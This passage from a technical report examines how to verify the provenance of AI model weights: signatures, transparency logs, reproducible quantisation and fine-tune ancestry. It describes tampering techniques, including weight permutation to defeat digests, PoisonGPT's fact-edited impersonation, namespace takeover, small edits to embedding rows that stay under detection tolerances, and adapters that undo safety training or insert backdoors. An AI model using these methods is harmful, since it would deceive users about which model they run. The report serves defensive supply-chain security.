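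### Who signed first

When two valid signatures on the same file name different people, a transparency log can show which one came first. Suppose a developer's signature entered Sigstore's log on 1 March and a copier's on 10 April. Nobody can backdate an entry without being detected, so the developer has good evidence of signing that digest at least 40 days before the copier's entry.

The evidence is stronger if the developer logs the signature before releasing the weights. The log entry contains a digest, which doesn't disclose the model. Anyone who gets the files from the public release can only sign them later, so an earlier entry by someone else would point to a leak, a theft or an insider.

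Sigstore's log orders only the signatures that people submit to it. IBM no longer uses Sigstore for Granite 5.0, so the first stranger who signs one of those models through Sigstore will have the earliest entry. Signing first also doesn't show who trained the model. A thief can sign before the victim does, and a distributor that signs another company's unsigned model will often be its first signer. Intermediate versions saved during training would be better evidence of who trained it, since someone who copied only the finished weights wouldn't have them.

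A copier can also avoid the comparison by changing the model's digest, which is easy to do without changing the model. The log can match two entries only if their digests are equal.

### Swapping two hidden units

The units in the layers between a neural network's input and output are called *hidden units*, and their order in the file is arbitrary. For example, a network might have two inputs and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies the inputs by 0.75 and 0.5 and adds the results. The second does the same with −0.25 and 1.0. Each unit replaces a negative sum with zero. The output is 1.0 times the first unit plus 0.5 times the second.

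To swap the units, a copier writes the second unit's input weights before the first's and exchanges the two output weights. For inputs of 1 and 1, the original computes $1.0 \times 1.25 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 1.625$. The swapped network adds the same two products in the opposite order.

| | Original file | Swapped file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights in stored order | 0.75, 0.5, −0.25, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 | −0.25, 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 |
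| Output for inputs (1, 1) | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Output for inputs (2, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Toy digest | 890 | 610 |

The developer's signature on the original is 2323, which yields 890 under the key (3233, 17). The swapped file hashes to 610, so the check fails even though the network behaves exactly as before. The copier can sign 610 with their own key, and no log will contain an earlier entry for that hash.

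The same holds for a layer of any width. Let $W$ hold the weights into the hidden units and $V$ the weights out of them, and let $f$ be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units. Since $f$ acts on each unit separately, $f(PWx) = P f(Wx)$, and therefore

$$(VP^{\mathsf T})\, f(PWx) = VP^{\mathsf T}P\, f(Wx) = V f(Wx).$$

A layer with 4,096 hidden units can be written in $4096!$ orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. Reordering the units in a large network changes the order in which the computer adds them up, so rounding may alter the last digits of a result, but no user would notice.

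A signer could sort the units by some fixed rule before hashing, so that every reordering gave the same digest, but a copier could still change the digest by doubling all the weights into a unit and halving those out of it, which also leaves the function unchanged. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, list further transformations for language models, including rotations applied consistently across all layers. A copier who accepts a barely perceptible change in the model's behaviour can also add a little random noise to the weights. Recognising a disguised copy takes a statistical comparison of the weights, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) surveys fingerprints designed to survive such rearrangements.

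### A missing letter

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the company Mithril Security showed in *PoisonGPT* how easily an altered model can be passed off as somebody else's. They started with GPT-J-6B, a language model by the research group EleutherAI, and used ROME, a method for editing a single fact in a model, to make it answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the h.

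The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%, so anyone who tested the download that way would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two published what they had done.

The OMS format didn't exist yet. If EleutherAI had been signing its models and a user had checked the download against EleutherAI's identity, the check would have caught the edit. The user would have needed to know beforehand that EleutherAI signed its models, because otherwise an unsigned download would have looked normal. They would also have needed to know the exact identity it signed under, or they might have copied the misspelt name from the attacker's download page.

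Someone who looks that closely at the name might have noticed the missing letter without a signature. The signature helps mainly because a company can carefully enter the right identity once and have a program check every later download against it.

Huynh and Hardouin complained that users have no way to tie weights to the data and code that produced them, and announced their own product to do it. A signature from EleutherAI would have defeated this trick by showing users whose model they had, but it would not have tied the weights to their data and code.

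### Abandoned account names

A correctly spelt name can also lead to the wrong model. Programs refer to a model on Hugging Face as Author/ModelName, where Author is the account name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, found that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again.

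If the organisation deletes its account, programs that request the model get an error until somebody takes over the name, so users have a warning. The danger is harder to see after an acquisition. The old owner transfers its models to the new one, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new. These requests keep working even after the old owner deletes its account. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's files.

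Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which let customers run models from Hugging Face. Both offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their machine. When the service ran the model, they gained access to the environment it ran in. They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that refer to account names that anyone could register. Google has scanned daily for orphaned models and blocked their deployment since they reported the problem in February 2025.

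A signature check would have stopped these takeovers if the original author had signed the model and the service had stored the author's identity before the account disappeared. The check would also have had to run before the service loaded any files, because the attacker's code runs on loading. Registering a name on Hugging Face doesn't give the attacker the author's e-mail account or certificate. But if the author's organisation has closed and let its domain lapse, an attacker may be able to buy the domain, recreate the e-mail address and sign under the old identity.

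If nobody intends to update a model, developers can use a simpler remedy than a signature. Saraf and Balassiano advise them to name the exact revision they want. Hugging Face stores models in Git, which identifies each revision by a digest that depends on all its files. An attacker who takes over the model's name cannot produce other files with the same identifier, so the download fails. The user only needs to have recorded the identifier while the real model was still there. A signature is more useful when the model changes, because it lets the user accept a new version from the same signer without knowing its digest in advance.

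### Llama3-V

Both of those attacks distributed altered or malicious files under somebody else's name. In the Llama3-V case, a team apparently put its own name on somebody else's model.

Three developers, two of them students at Stanford University, announced Llama3-V, a model that could process images as well as text, on 29 May 2024. They said a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V could be trained for $500. Users soon noticed that Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the code was highly similar, with some variables renamed, and the tokenizer was the same, including special symbols the Chinese team had newly defined. Yicai's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* adds that the configuration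 files matched too.

ModelBest then tested Llama3-V on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of Chinese texts more than 2,200 years old. ModelBest's team had spent months scanning and annotating the characters and had not published the data. Llama3-V could read them, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. This is much stronger evidence of copying than similar code is. Another team might have imitated the published architecture, but a model it trained independently is very unlikely to have learned to read these characters with the same errors.

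The two students apologised within a week of the launch and withdrew the model. They said the third developer had written the code. Zhu and Zhao (2024) report in *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* that the students had asked him for the training code as proof of originality and received no answer.

Others compared the weights directly. TomoshibiAkira (2024), in *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights*, wrote a script that compares the two models matrix by matrix, and noted that even the names of the matrices agree. A republished summary, IT Services Circle's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, says the differences looked like random noise with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014. That would be consistent with someone copying the weights and adding noise to disguise them, but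 the summary doesn't say who made the measurement. Some similarity was to be expected because MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 is built on Meta's Llama 3, and any two models fine-tuned from Llama 3 have many nearly equal weights. The bamboo slips are better evidence because a shared base model can't explain them.

A signature on Llama3-V would have verified and been accurate, because the people named as its publishers had published it. A signature on MiniCPM would have been of little use to someone who downloaded Llama3-V, because they would have had to suspect MiniCPM in particular and try its signature on the files. Even then, the check would have failed if the weights differed by random noise.

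A signed manifest might still have given a suspicious user a lead. If the copier had left the tokenizer or configuration file unchanged, its digest would have matched the one ModelBest had signed. People often reuse tokenizers legitimately, so a match would not have proved that the weights were copied, but a matching tokenizer that included symbols invented for MiniCPM would have been a good reason to examine the weights.

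## Quantised files: can anyone check them against the signed original?

People who quantise a model change its digest, as a copier might to hide where the model came from, but they usually name the original openly. Someone who wants to run a Granite model on a laptop may download a volunteer's 4-bit version, and IBM's signature on the original won't verify against that file.

Anyone can repeat quantisation, unlike most other alterations. If a user quantises the signed original and the result matches the volunteer's file bit for bit, the user knows that the file is a faithful version of what IBM signed. Repeating a transformation from its recorded inputs and comparing the outputs is called *re-derivation*. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, October 2026) reported that none of 198 popular sets of quantised files came with all the information re-derivation requires, but that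 surprisingly little was missing.

### A block of four weights

Many people who run models on their own computers use llama.cpp, an open-source program. Its file format, GGUF, puts everything the program needs into one file: the weights, the tokenizer, the chat template and the *metadata*, a list of labelled facts about the model. Quantising the weights can make this file much smaller. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) converted Llama-3.1-8B to one of the 3-bit formats, which shrank the file by 75% and lowered the average score on five benchmarks only from 69.5 to 68.1.

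llama.cpp quantises weights in blocks. In Q4_0, an older 4-bit format, a block has 32 weights. The program stores one scale $s$ for the whole block and, for each weight $w$, a code $q$, which is a whole number from −8 to 7. (Four bits can hold sixteen different values.) To run the model, the program multiplies the two again:

$$q = \text{round}(w / s), \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot q.$$

The toy model from the first section, with weights 0.75, 0.5, −0.25 and 1.0, can serve as a small block. Its largest weight is 1.0 and the largest code is 7, so 1/7 is a natural scale. A 16-bit number can't hold 1/7 exactly. The nearest values are about 0.142822 below and 0.142944 above.

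| Weight | Code with scale 0.142822 | Reconstructed weight | Code with scale 0.142944 | Reconstructed weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.714 | 5 | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | **4** | 0.571 | **3** | 0.429 |
| −0.25 | −2 | −0.286 | −2 | −0.286 |
| 1.0 | 7 | 1.000 | 7 | 1.001 |

The weight 0.5 lies almost exactly halfway between two codes, so changing the last bit of the scale is enough to tip it from 4 to 3. Neither version is wrong. The squared errors add up to 0.0076 in both. But when all four inputs are 1, the first version outputs 2.00 and the second 1.86. (In a large network, many such errors cancel out.)

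The first scale, read as a 16-bit pattern, is the integer 12434. The program adds 8 to each of the four codes to avoid negative numbers, then packs them into a second 16-bit integer, 56431. The toy hash turns these two integers into the digest 945. The second version, stored as 12435 and 56175, has the digest 802, and the signed original had the digest 26. All three files hold the same model in the everyday sense, but their digests differ, so a signature on one fails on the other two.

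Nobody can recover the original weights from the quantised file, because rounding discards information. The altered weight from the first section, 0.75048828125, also gets the code 5, so the signed file and the altered file have the same quantised version. A successful re-derivation therefore proves that quantising the signed weights produces this file, which is all the user needs to know, even though the volunteer may have started from different weights.

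Newer formats are more elaborate. Q4_K groups 256 weights into a *superblock*. According to Modular's *block_Q4_K*, each superblock has a 16-bit scale, a 16-bit minimum, 12 bytes of smaller scales and minimums for groups of weights within it, and 128 bytes of codes. That makes 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. The program tries several candidates for these scales, instead of computing them with a simple division, and keeps the one that reconstructs the weights with the smallest error. The result can depend on the computer.

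### What publishers write down

Software distributors have dealt with a similar problem for years. Programmers publish source code that people can read, but users run compiled programs, and a dishonest distributor could compile something else. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, call a build process reproducible if everyone who compiles the same version of the source with the same dependencies gets identical bytes. Users can then compare the digest of a download with the digests that other people got. The approach works at scale, since more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass tests of reproducibility.

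Liu and Tsai asked how many quantised models would allow the same comparison. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198, from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each, preferably in the popular format Q4_K_M, and looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights from which the publisher made the file;
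- the version of the quantisation program;
- the *importance matrix*, if the publisher used one. This is a file of statistics, computed by running the model on sample text, that tells the program which weights need the most accuracy;
- something about the build of the program, such as the compiler, its settings or the type of processor.

No repository had all four. For 148 of them, the weights and any importance matrix were available, and only a record of the program's version and build was missing. That count is generous because Liu and Tsai accepted public weights from whatever base model the repository named. If the file came from a fine-tuned model, the named base may be that model's parent, and quantising the parent would not reproduce the file. Only 111 repositories qualify if the publisher must supply full-precision weights in the same place.

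The zero partly reflects the file format. The GGUF specification, which Debian distributes as *gguf.md*, has standard fields for the names and web addresses of the parent models and for the person who quantised the file. These are free text, so whoever makes the file can write anything in them. The specification has no standard field for the source's digest or the build of the program, but publishers may add their own fields, so they could already record both.

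Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their repositories. On 19 of the 198 cards, the publisher named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those 19 came from two publishers who use a standard template. Nobody named the compiler or the processor type.

Even without a record of the build, a verifier can sometimes reproduce a file by guessing the build and checking whether the digests match. A match is just as convincing after a guess, and for some formats the build may not matter. The census therefore shows that publishers don't document their work well enough for a reliable check. It doesn't show how many of the 198 files a patient verifier could reproduce, though Liu and Tsai know of at least three.

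### Trying it

Those three come from a trial on four repositories published by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. Each repository contains a full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix, and versions in Q4_K_M and in Q8_0, a simpler 8-bit format. Its model card lists the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai therefore had eight quantised files to reproduce, all from Alibaba's Qwen family of models.

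On every machine they tried, they reproduced only one of the Q8_0 files and none of the four Q4_K_M files by following the cards alone. Many individual *tensors* (the matrices or lists in which a model stores its weights) did match. When they used the publisher's actual recipe, seven of the eight files matched on a computer with an x86 processor, the kind in most desktop computers and servers.

The recipe was missing because "Q4_K_M" names a preset. The program stores most tensors in Q4_K and some in more precise formats, and this publisher had changed which ones without changing the name on the card. In the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher kept some tensors at 32 bits. The file's header lists the format of every tensor, so a verifier can copy the recipe from there. For the smallest Qwen3.5 model, Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 of the publisher's quantised versions this way, but none from the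 names alone.

The table gives the number of matching tensors. Arm processors are common in phones and Apple's computers. The last row is an IBM model from the same publisher, which Liu and Tsai added to test whether the result held outside the Qwen family.

| File | Tensors | Arm, card only | Arm, with recipe | x86, card only | x86, with recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 260 | **335** |
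| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 184 | 252 | 341 | **441** |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 299 | **335** |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | **339** | not needed | **339** | not needed |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 141 | not needed | 170 | not needed |
| Granite-4.2-3B, Q4_K_M | 363 | not tested | not tested | 263 | **363** |

The one failure among the eight is the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B. The publisher made it with an older llama.cpp release, which compiles differently depending on the machine's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and settings, and the best matched only half the tensors. The publisher most likely used another combination, but a verifier who has only the failed attempts can't rule out tampering.

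All these matches cover only the weights. Liu and Tsai left out the metadata because the program writes the local path of the importance matrix into it, and that path differs between computers. They also took the tokenizer and chat template from the published file rather than rebuilding them. An attacker can hide instructions in a template, so a verifier who compares only the weights has to check the template separately against the signed original.

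The conversion before quantisation also needs checking. Developers generally publish and sign their weights in another format, and the publisher of the quantised file first converts them to a full-precision GGUF file. Liu and Tsai started from that converted file. For one further Qwen model they also repeated the conversion, and the result matched the publisher's file in every bit, including the metadata. A newer version of the converter reproduced the weights but wrote different metadata. This suggests that conversion is easier to reproduce than quantisation, though one model is a small sample.

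The four Qwen repositories, the IBM one and the one used for the conversion test all come from the same publisher. Another publisher may use modified software or a private importance matrix, and then supplying the recipe wouldn't be enough.

### One rounding or two

With the right recipe, the Q4_K_M files matched on x86 but not on Arm, because the two kinds of processor round differently. On Arm, only 193 of the smallest model's 335 tensors matched.

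Quantisation programs often compute $a \cdot b + c$. A processor can round the product, add $c$ and round again, or it can do both operations in one step, a *fused multiply-add*, and round only at the end. If a computer keeps three significant digits, the two methods give different results for $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$. The exact product is 5.6088, so rounding twice gives $5.61 - 5.60 = 0.01$, while rounding once gives 0.0088. The fused result is more accurate, but anyone who wants identical bytes needs every computer to use the same method.

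In llama.cpp, such sums occur in the search for the best scale. If two candidate scales have almost equal errors, rounding determines which one is chosen. A different choice may move some weights to a neighbouring code, as in the toy block. The compiler uses fused operations by default on Arm, but for x86, recent llama.cpp releases compile this code for a basic processor that doesn't have them.

A llama.cpp contributor had reported this cause in July 2026 and proposed fixing it with the compiler setting -ffp-contract=off, which prevents fusing. Liu and Tsai confirmed the cause and the fix by quantising one model into four formats on an Arm machine and an x86 machine. With default settings, only the Q8_0 files were identical across the two machines, because that format involves no search. The files matched in all four formats once fusing was switched off. Repeating a run on the same machine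 with the same program always gave the same file, so the differences were not random.

About 0.22% of the weights differed between the two default Q4_K_M files, usually by tiny amounts. These differences are harmless to a user, but they mean the files' digests don't match. Software developers can often make two builds identical by removing timestamps and file paths from the output, but here the differences are in the weights themselves.

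In Liu and Tsai's test of one model on one text collection, switching off fusing barely reduced quality. *Perplexity*, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is about as large as the uncertainty of the measurement. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had still not turned fusing off by default.

With fusing off, five of the eight files matched on Arm and seven on x86. On Arm, two of the Q8_0 files still had one tensor that didn't match, because it contains blocks in which all weights are zero and the two processors store different codes for them. These blocks have a scale of zero, so any code multiplied by it gives zero. The models are therefore numerically identical, but their digests differ.

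### Why the importance matrix has to come with the file

Naming the text used to compute an importance matrix may not be enough for others to reproduce the matrix exactly. Liu and Tsai downloaded the text linked on one model card, ran the same llama.cpp release on it and compared the result with the published matrix. All 186 entries were there, with the right token counts, but the importance values in every one were slightly off, typically by 0.0055%. An Arm and an x86 machine also produced different values from each other, and switching off fusing didn't help.

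These small differences affect the search for scales. When Liu and Tsai quantised the model with their own importance matrix, 141 of 335 tensors came out different, even though the same recipe and settings had previously reproduced the file exactly. The publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself, and a signed record has to contain its digest so that nobody can swap it later.

Liu and Tsai suspect that the publisher computed the matrix in a way they didn't try. They had tested only ordinary processors, and graphics processors may add long sums in a different order, which changes the rounding. llama.cpp runs quantisation itself on the ordinary processor, but other popular methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run on graphics processors. Liu and Tsai didn't test whether anyone can reproduce the output of those methods exactly.

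### A manifest of inputs

The person who quantises a model could sign the result. The signature would show who released the file, and for some files that is enough. For example, IBM uses an automated process, described in its *gguf*, to convert its Granite models to GGUF and publish them. If IBM signs those files, a user who trusts IBM can check them the same way as the originals. But a stranger's signature on a quantised Granite model doesn't show whether the stranger altered it.

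Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a list of inputs as well. The manifests in earlier sections list the files of a release. This one lists what went into making a file:

- the digest of the full-precision weights;
- the recipe, meaning the format of each tensor;
- the digest of the importance matrix;
- the llama.cpp release, the compiler setting and the processor type;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

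With such a manifest, a verifier can connect a quantised file to a developer's signature in four steps:

1. Check the developer's signature on the original weights.
2. Convert them to a full-precision GGUF file, and compare its digest with the one in the manifest.
3. Quantise that file with the recipe, importance matrix and settings in the manifest.
4. Compare the digest of the result with that of the file the quantiser published.

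A dishonest quantiser can sign a false manifest, but anyone with the inputs can show that it is false. Few other signed claims about models can be checked this way.

Most users will not make this check themselves, since they chose the small file to avoid downloading and handling the large one. Liu and Tsai would leave the work to *rebuilders*, independent volunteers or organisations that repeat the quantisation and publish signed reports in a transparency log, so that nobody can remove a report of a mismatch unnoticed. If repeating the quantisation honestly always gives the same bytes, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file.

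Experience with ordinary software suggests that finding people to rebuild files independently may be harder than getting the bytes to match. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that much important software is already reproducible but has very few independent verifiers, and that users gain nothing until somebody checks the builds and users' software acts on the result. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes one such verifier and calls for a network of them. A small number of quantised model files are very popular, so a few rebuilders could cover much of what people download.

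### Checking only a sample

A rebuilder might hope to save work by re-deriving a random sample of superblocks. Suppose a file has $N$ superblocks, an attacker has altered $m$ of them, and the verifier checks $k$ at random. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to choose the sample, and $\binom{N-m}{k}$ of them miss every altered superblock. The chance of catching the attacker is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

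The Q4_K part of a model with 1.5 billion weights holds about 1.1 billion of them, in 4.3 million superblocks. If the attacker altered only one superblock, the formula reduces to $P = k/N$. If they altered 1,000, $P$ is close to $1 - (1 - k/N)^{1000}$.

| Superblocks checked | Chance of detection, 1 altered | Chance of detection, 1,000 altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.23% | 90% |
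| 12,900 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 4,085,000 | 95% | almost 100% |

If an attacker alters 1,000 superblocks, checking a random 0.3% of the file gives a 95% chance of detection. If the attacker alters only one, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance. Sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread tampering but poor at detecting small changes, which can be enough to do harm.

Sampling also saves less work than it seems to, because the verifier has to know that the original weights behind each sampled superblock are the signed ones. If the developer signed one digest for a whole file, the verifier has to download and hash that entire file to check it, and might as well then quantise all of it.

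### Why "close enough" is not enough

When the digests differ, a verifier could measure the difference between the two files and accept small ones. Liu and Tsai examined how much an attacker could hide within such a tolerance. Without tampering, differences between machines mostly move a weight by about 1% of the typical spread of weights in its tensor, while changing a 4-bit code by one step moves it by about 27%. A verifier can therefore count the weights that moved noticeably and flag the file if there are too many.

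The threshold has to allow for every kind of computer an honest publisher might have used. Liu and Tsai based their threshold on five pairs of builds, and an attacker could change about 2 million codes at random places in the 1.5-billion-weight model without exceeding it.

Random changes to the weights do little damage, but carefully chosen ones can do more. A language model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word) by giving every possible token a score. In this model, the score is the sum of products $h_1 E_1 + h_2 E_2 + \dots$, where the numbers $h_i$ describe the text so far and the $E_i$ are the token's row of weights. If an attacker nudges every $E_i$ slightly up where $h_i$ is positive and slightly down where it is negative, each product grows slightly, and these increases add up to a much higher score. Liu and Tsai did this to single rows, keeping each change too small to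 show up in the statistics. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three sentences they tried.

One such row has 1,536 weights, which fill six superblocks. A verifier who checked 10,000 random superblocks would have only about a 1% chance of finding the change, while an exact comparison always finds it. The same attack is a problem for any scheme that accepts small deviations, including a draft standard for recording quantisation that has error tolerances for each layer.

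### What a match leaves open

Re-derivation checks whether a quantised file was faithfully produced from its source, but not whether either file is safe. If the original was maliciously prepared, faithful quantisation can yield a harmful file, and re-derivation would still confirm that file as faithful. Likewise, the manifest shows which importance matrix the quantiser used but not whether it was a sensible choice.

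A quantised file can be faithful to the signed original's weights and still be useless. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 official quantised files in a public model registry and found that seven didn't work. Six solved none of 164 test tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were low-precision versions of small models. Heavy rounding can ruin a small model without any tampering. Someone who rebuilt such a file with the same recipe would presumably get the same broken file and report a match.

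Less severe damage is harder to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether quantised models could still define rare words. Q4_K_M versions of models with at least a billion weights kept this ability, except for one publisher's version of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 5%. At lower precision, small models sometimes still used words fluently that they could no longer define. To catch files that don't work at all, the paper recommends asking the model about 100 common words or measuring its perplexity once. Neither test requires the original weights.

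## A fine-tuned product: Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Outsiders can repeat a quantisation if its publisher supplies the inputs, but they can rarely repeat a fine-tune, which depends on private training data and more computing power than most people have. They usually have to rely on the developer to name the base model. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool now called Grok Build, launched Composer 2 without naming its base model.

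### An identifier in the traffic

Composer 2 is Cursor's model for writing and editing software. In *Introducing Composer 2*, published on 19 March, Cursor credited the model's gains to "our first continued pretraining run" but didn't name the model it had started from.

A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays network messages and lets its owner read them. One message contained the model identifier accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Anysphere is Cursor's company, "kimi-k2p5" refers to Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

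The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery instead. They probably came second, since Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* says Moonshot engineers publicly analysed the model after a developer found the identifier.

Cursor confirmed almost immediately that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called leaving Kimi out of the launch post "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model, according to The Decoder.

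Moonshot first raised possible violations of its licence, which requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Kimi K2.5 prominently in commercial products. Cursor earned more than that, Tech Newsday reports, and its interface mentioned only Composer 2. Moonshot then congratulated Cursor in a post quoted by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The post doesn't mention the credit requirement, so it's unclear whether Cursor was exempt from it under the partnership.

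Cursor named Kimi K2.5 as the base model later that month, in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). When it released the next version in May, it named the same base in the launch post itself, *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

Other companies build products the same way. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (Wu, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists the coding companies Cognition and Cosine, and the legal AI company Harvey, which retrained Kimi K3 for about two months to make its model Tenet.

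### What fine-tuning does to the bytes

Fine-tuning consists of many small steps. In each step, the training program measures the model's error on some examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

The toy model from the first section outputs 2 when all four inputs are 1. Suppose the right answer is 2.1. *Gradient descent*, the basic training method, adds to each weight the error (0.1) times the input (1) times a small number, the learning rate. Each weight should grow by 0.0001 with a learning rate of 0.001, or by 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.01, but the file can hold only the nearest 16-bit value.

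| Weight | Stored integer, signed file | After a step of 0.0001 | After a step of 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 14848 | 14848 | 14850 |
| 0.5 | 14336 | 14336 | 14338 |
| −0.25 | 46080 | 46079 | 46072 |
| 1.0 | 15360 | 15360 | 15361 |
| Toy digest | **26** | **725** | **405** |

Rounding erases the smaller step for three of the four weights, because 16-bit numbers just above 0.75 are about 0.0005 apart. They are closer together near zero, so the −0.25 weight does change, and that one change is enough to change the digest. The developer's signature fails on both new files.

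Something similar seems to have happened in Composer 2, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor let reinforcement learning adjust all of them. After each step, it sent the servers running the model only the differences from the previous version, which compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". If that means about five, the differences took up about 0.04 bits per weight. If more than about 0.4% of the weights had changed in no particular pattern, just listing which ones would have taken more space than that. A single step therefore probably left over 99% of the stored weights unchanged, but a signature on the previous version would have failed on the new one.

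Cursor also retrains models that are already in use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' reactions into training data and releases an improved Composer as often as every five hours. If Cursor signed its models, each version would need a new signature.

Even Cursor probably could not reproduce Composer 2 bit for bit. Training ran across three regions, and the machines that produced practice attempts could switch to newer weights halfway through an attempt, so what the model learned from depended partly on network timing. Outsiders also lack the training data. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor has not disclosed the data for Composer 2.5 either.

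### What signatures would have shown

If Moonshot had signed Kimi K2.5 in the OMS format, Cursor could have checked its copy before training and avoided spending heavily on retraining a model that somebody had tampered with. Cursor's customers would have learned nothing from Moonshot's signature, even if they had the Composer 2 weights, because verification would have failed on those weights just as it would on a model unrelated to Kimi.

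If Cursor had signed Composer 2, the signature would have shown that Cursor released it, which nobody disputed. Cursor could have included the base model's name and digest in the signed statement, and standard component lists have a field for a model's ancestor. But Cursor could also have omitted the base model from the signed statement, as it did from its launch post.

Customers couldn't have checked either signature, because they send requests to Cursor's servers and get text back. According to Cursor's *Composer*, Composer 2.5 is available only inside Cursor. An investigator with both sets of weights could have tested them for shared ancestry with a statistic called a weight fingerprint, but outsiders didn't have Composer 2's weights.

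So the public learned about the base model from an unsigned label. Anyone at Cursor could have typed a different name, so the label is worthless as cryptographic evidence. It was still good evidence of ancestry, because Cursor had apparently written it for its own use and had no obvious reason to name its model after somebody else's. The discovery also took some luck, since Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

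### Adapters leave the signed file alone

A company that trains an adapter instead adds very few numbers to the model. Take a layer whose matrix $W$ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 consists of a matrix $B$ with 4096 rows and 16 columns and a matrix $A$ with 16 rows and 4096 columns. Together they hold

$$4096 \times 16 + 16 \times 4096 = 131{,}072$$

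numbers, about 0.8% as many as $W$. Training changes only these and leaves the 16.8 million weights in $W$ alone, so the signature on the base still verifies.

Even so, a tiny adapter can reverse what the signed model does. In the toy model, $W$ is the row (0.75, 0.5, −0.25, 1.0). Let $B$ be the single number −1 and $A$ the row (1, 1, 1, 1). Then

$$W + BA = (-0.25,\ -0.5,\ -1.25,\ 0),$$

and the output for four ones changes from 2 to −2. In a language model, an adapter could undo safety training or add a backdoor in the same way. Safety tests that the developer ran on the base are no more informative about the combination than the signature is.

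The OMS program rejects files that the manifest doesn't list, so it would detect an adapter in the same folder as the base but not one in a separate folder. To protect the combination, an operator can sign a new manifest that lists the base, the adapter and the settings file. The settings matter because LoRA software multiplies $BA$ by a scaling factor before adding it, so anyone who can edit that factor can strengthen the adapter or switch it off.

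Operators often merge an adapter into the base to save computation when the model runs. In the toy model, the merged weights are stored as 46080, 47104, 48384 and 0. Their digest is 202 instead of 26, so the signature on the base does not verify for the merged weights.

Merging is simple arithmetic, so other people can repeat it. If the operator publishes the adapter, a verifier can merge it into the signed base with the same program and compare digests, as with a quantised file. Without the adapter, the verifier can subtract $W$ from the merged matrix. Apart from rounding errors, the result is $BA$, which has a rank of at most 16, while the difference between two unrelated matrices of this size would almost certainly have rank 4096. Someone who has both files and suspects the right base can therefore easily recognise a merged adapter.

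### Who produced Composer 2?

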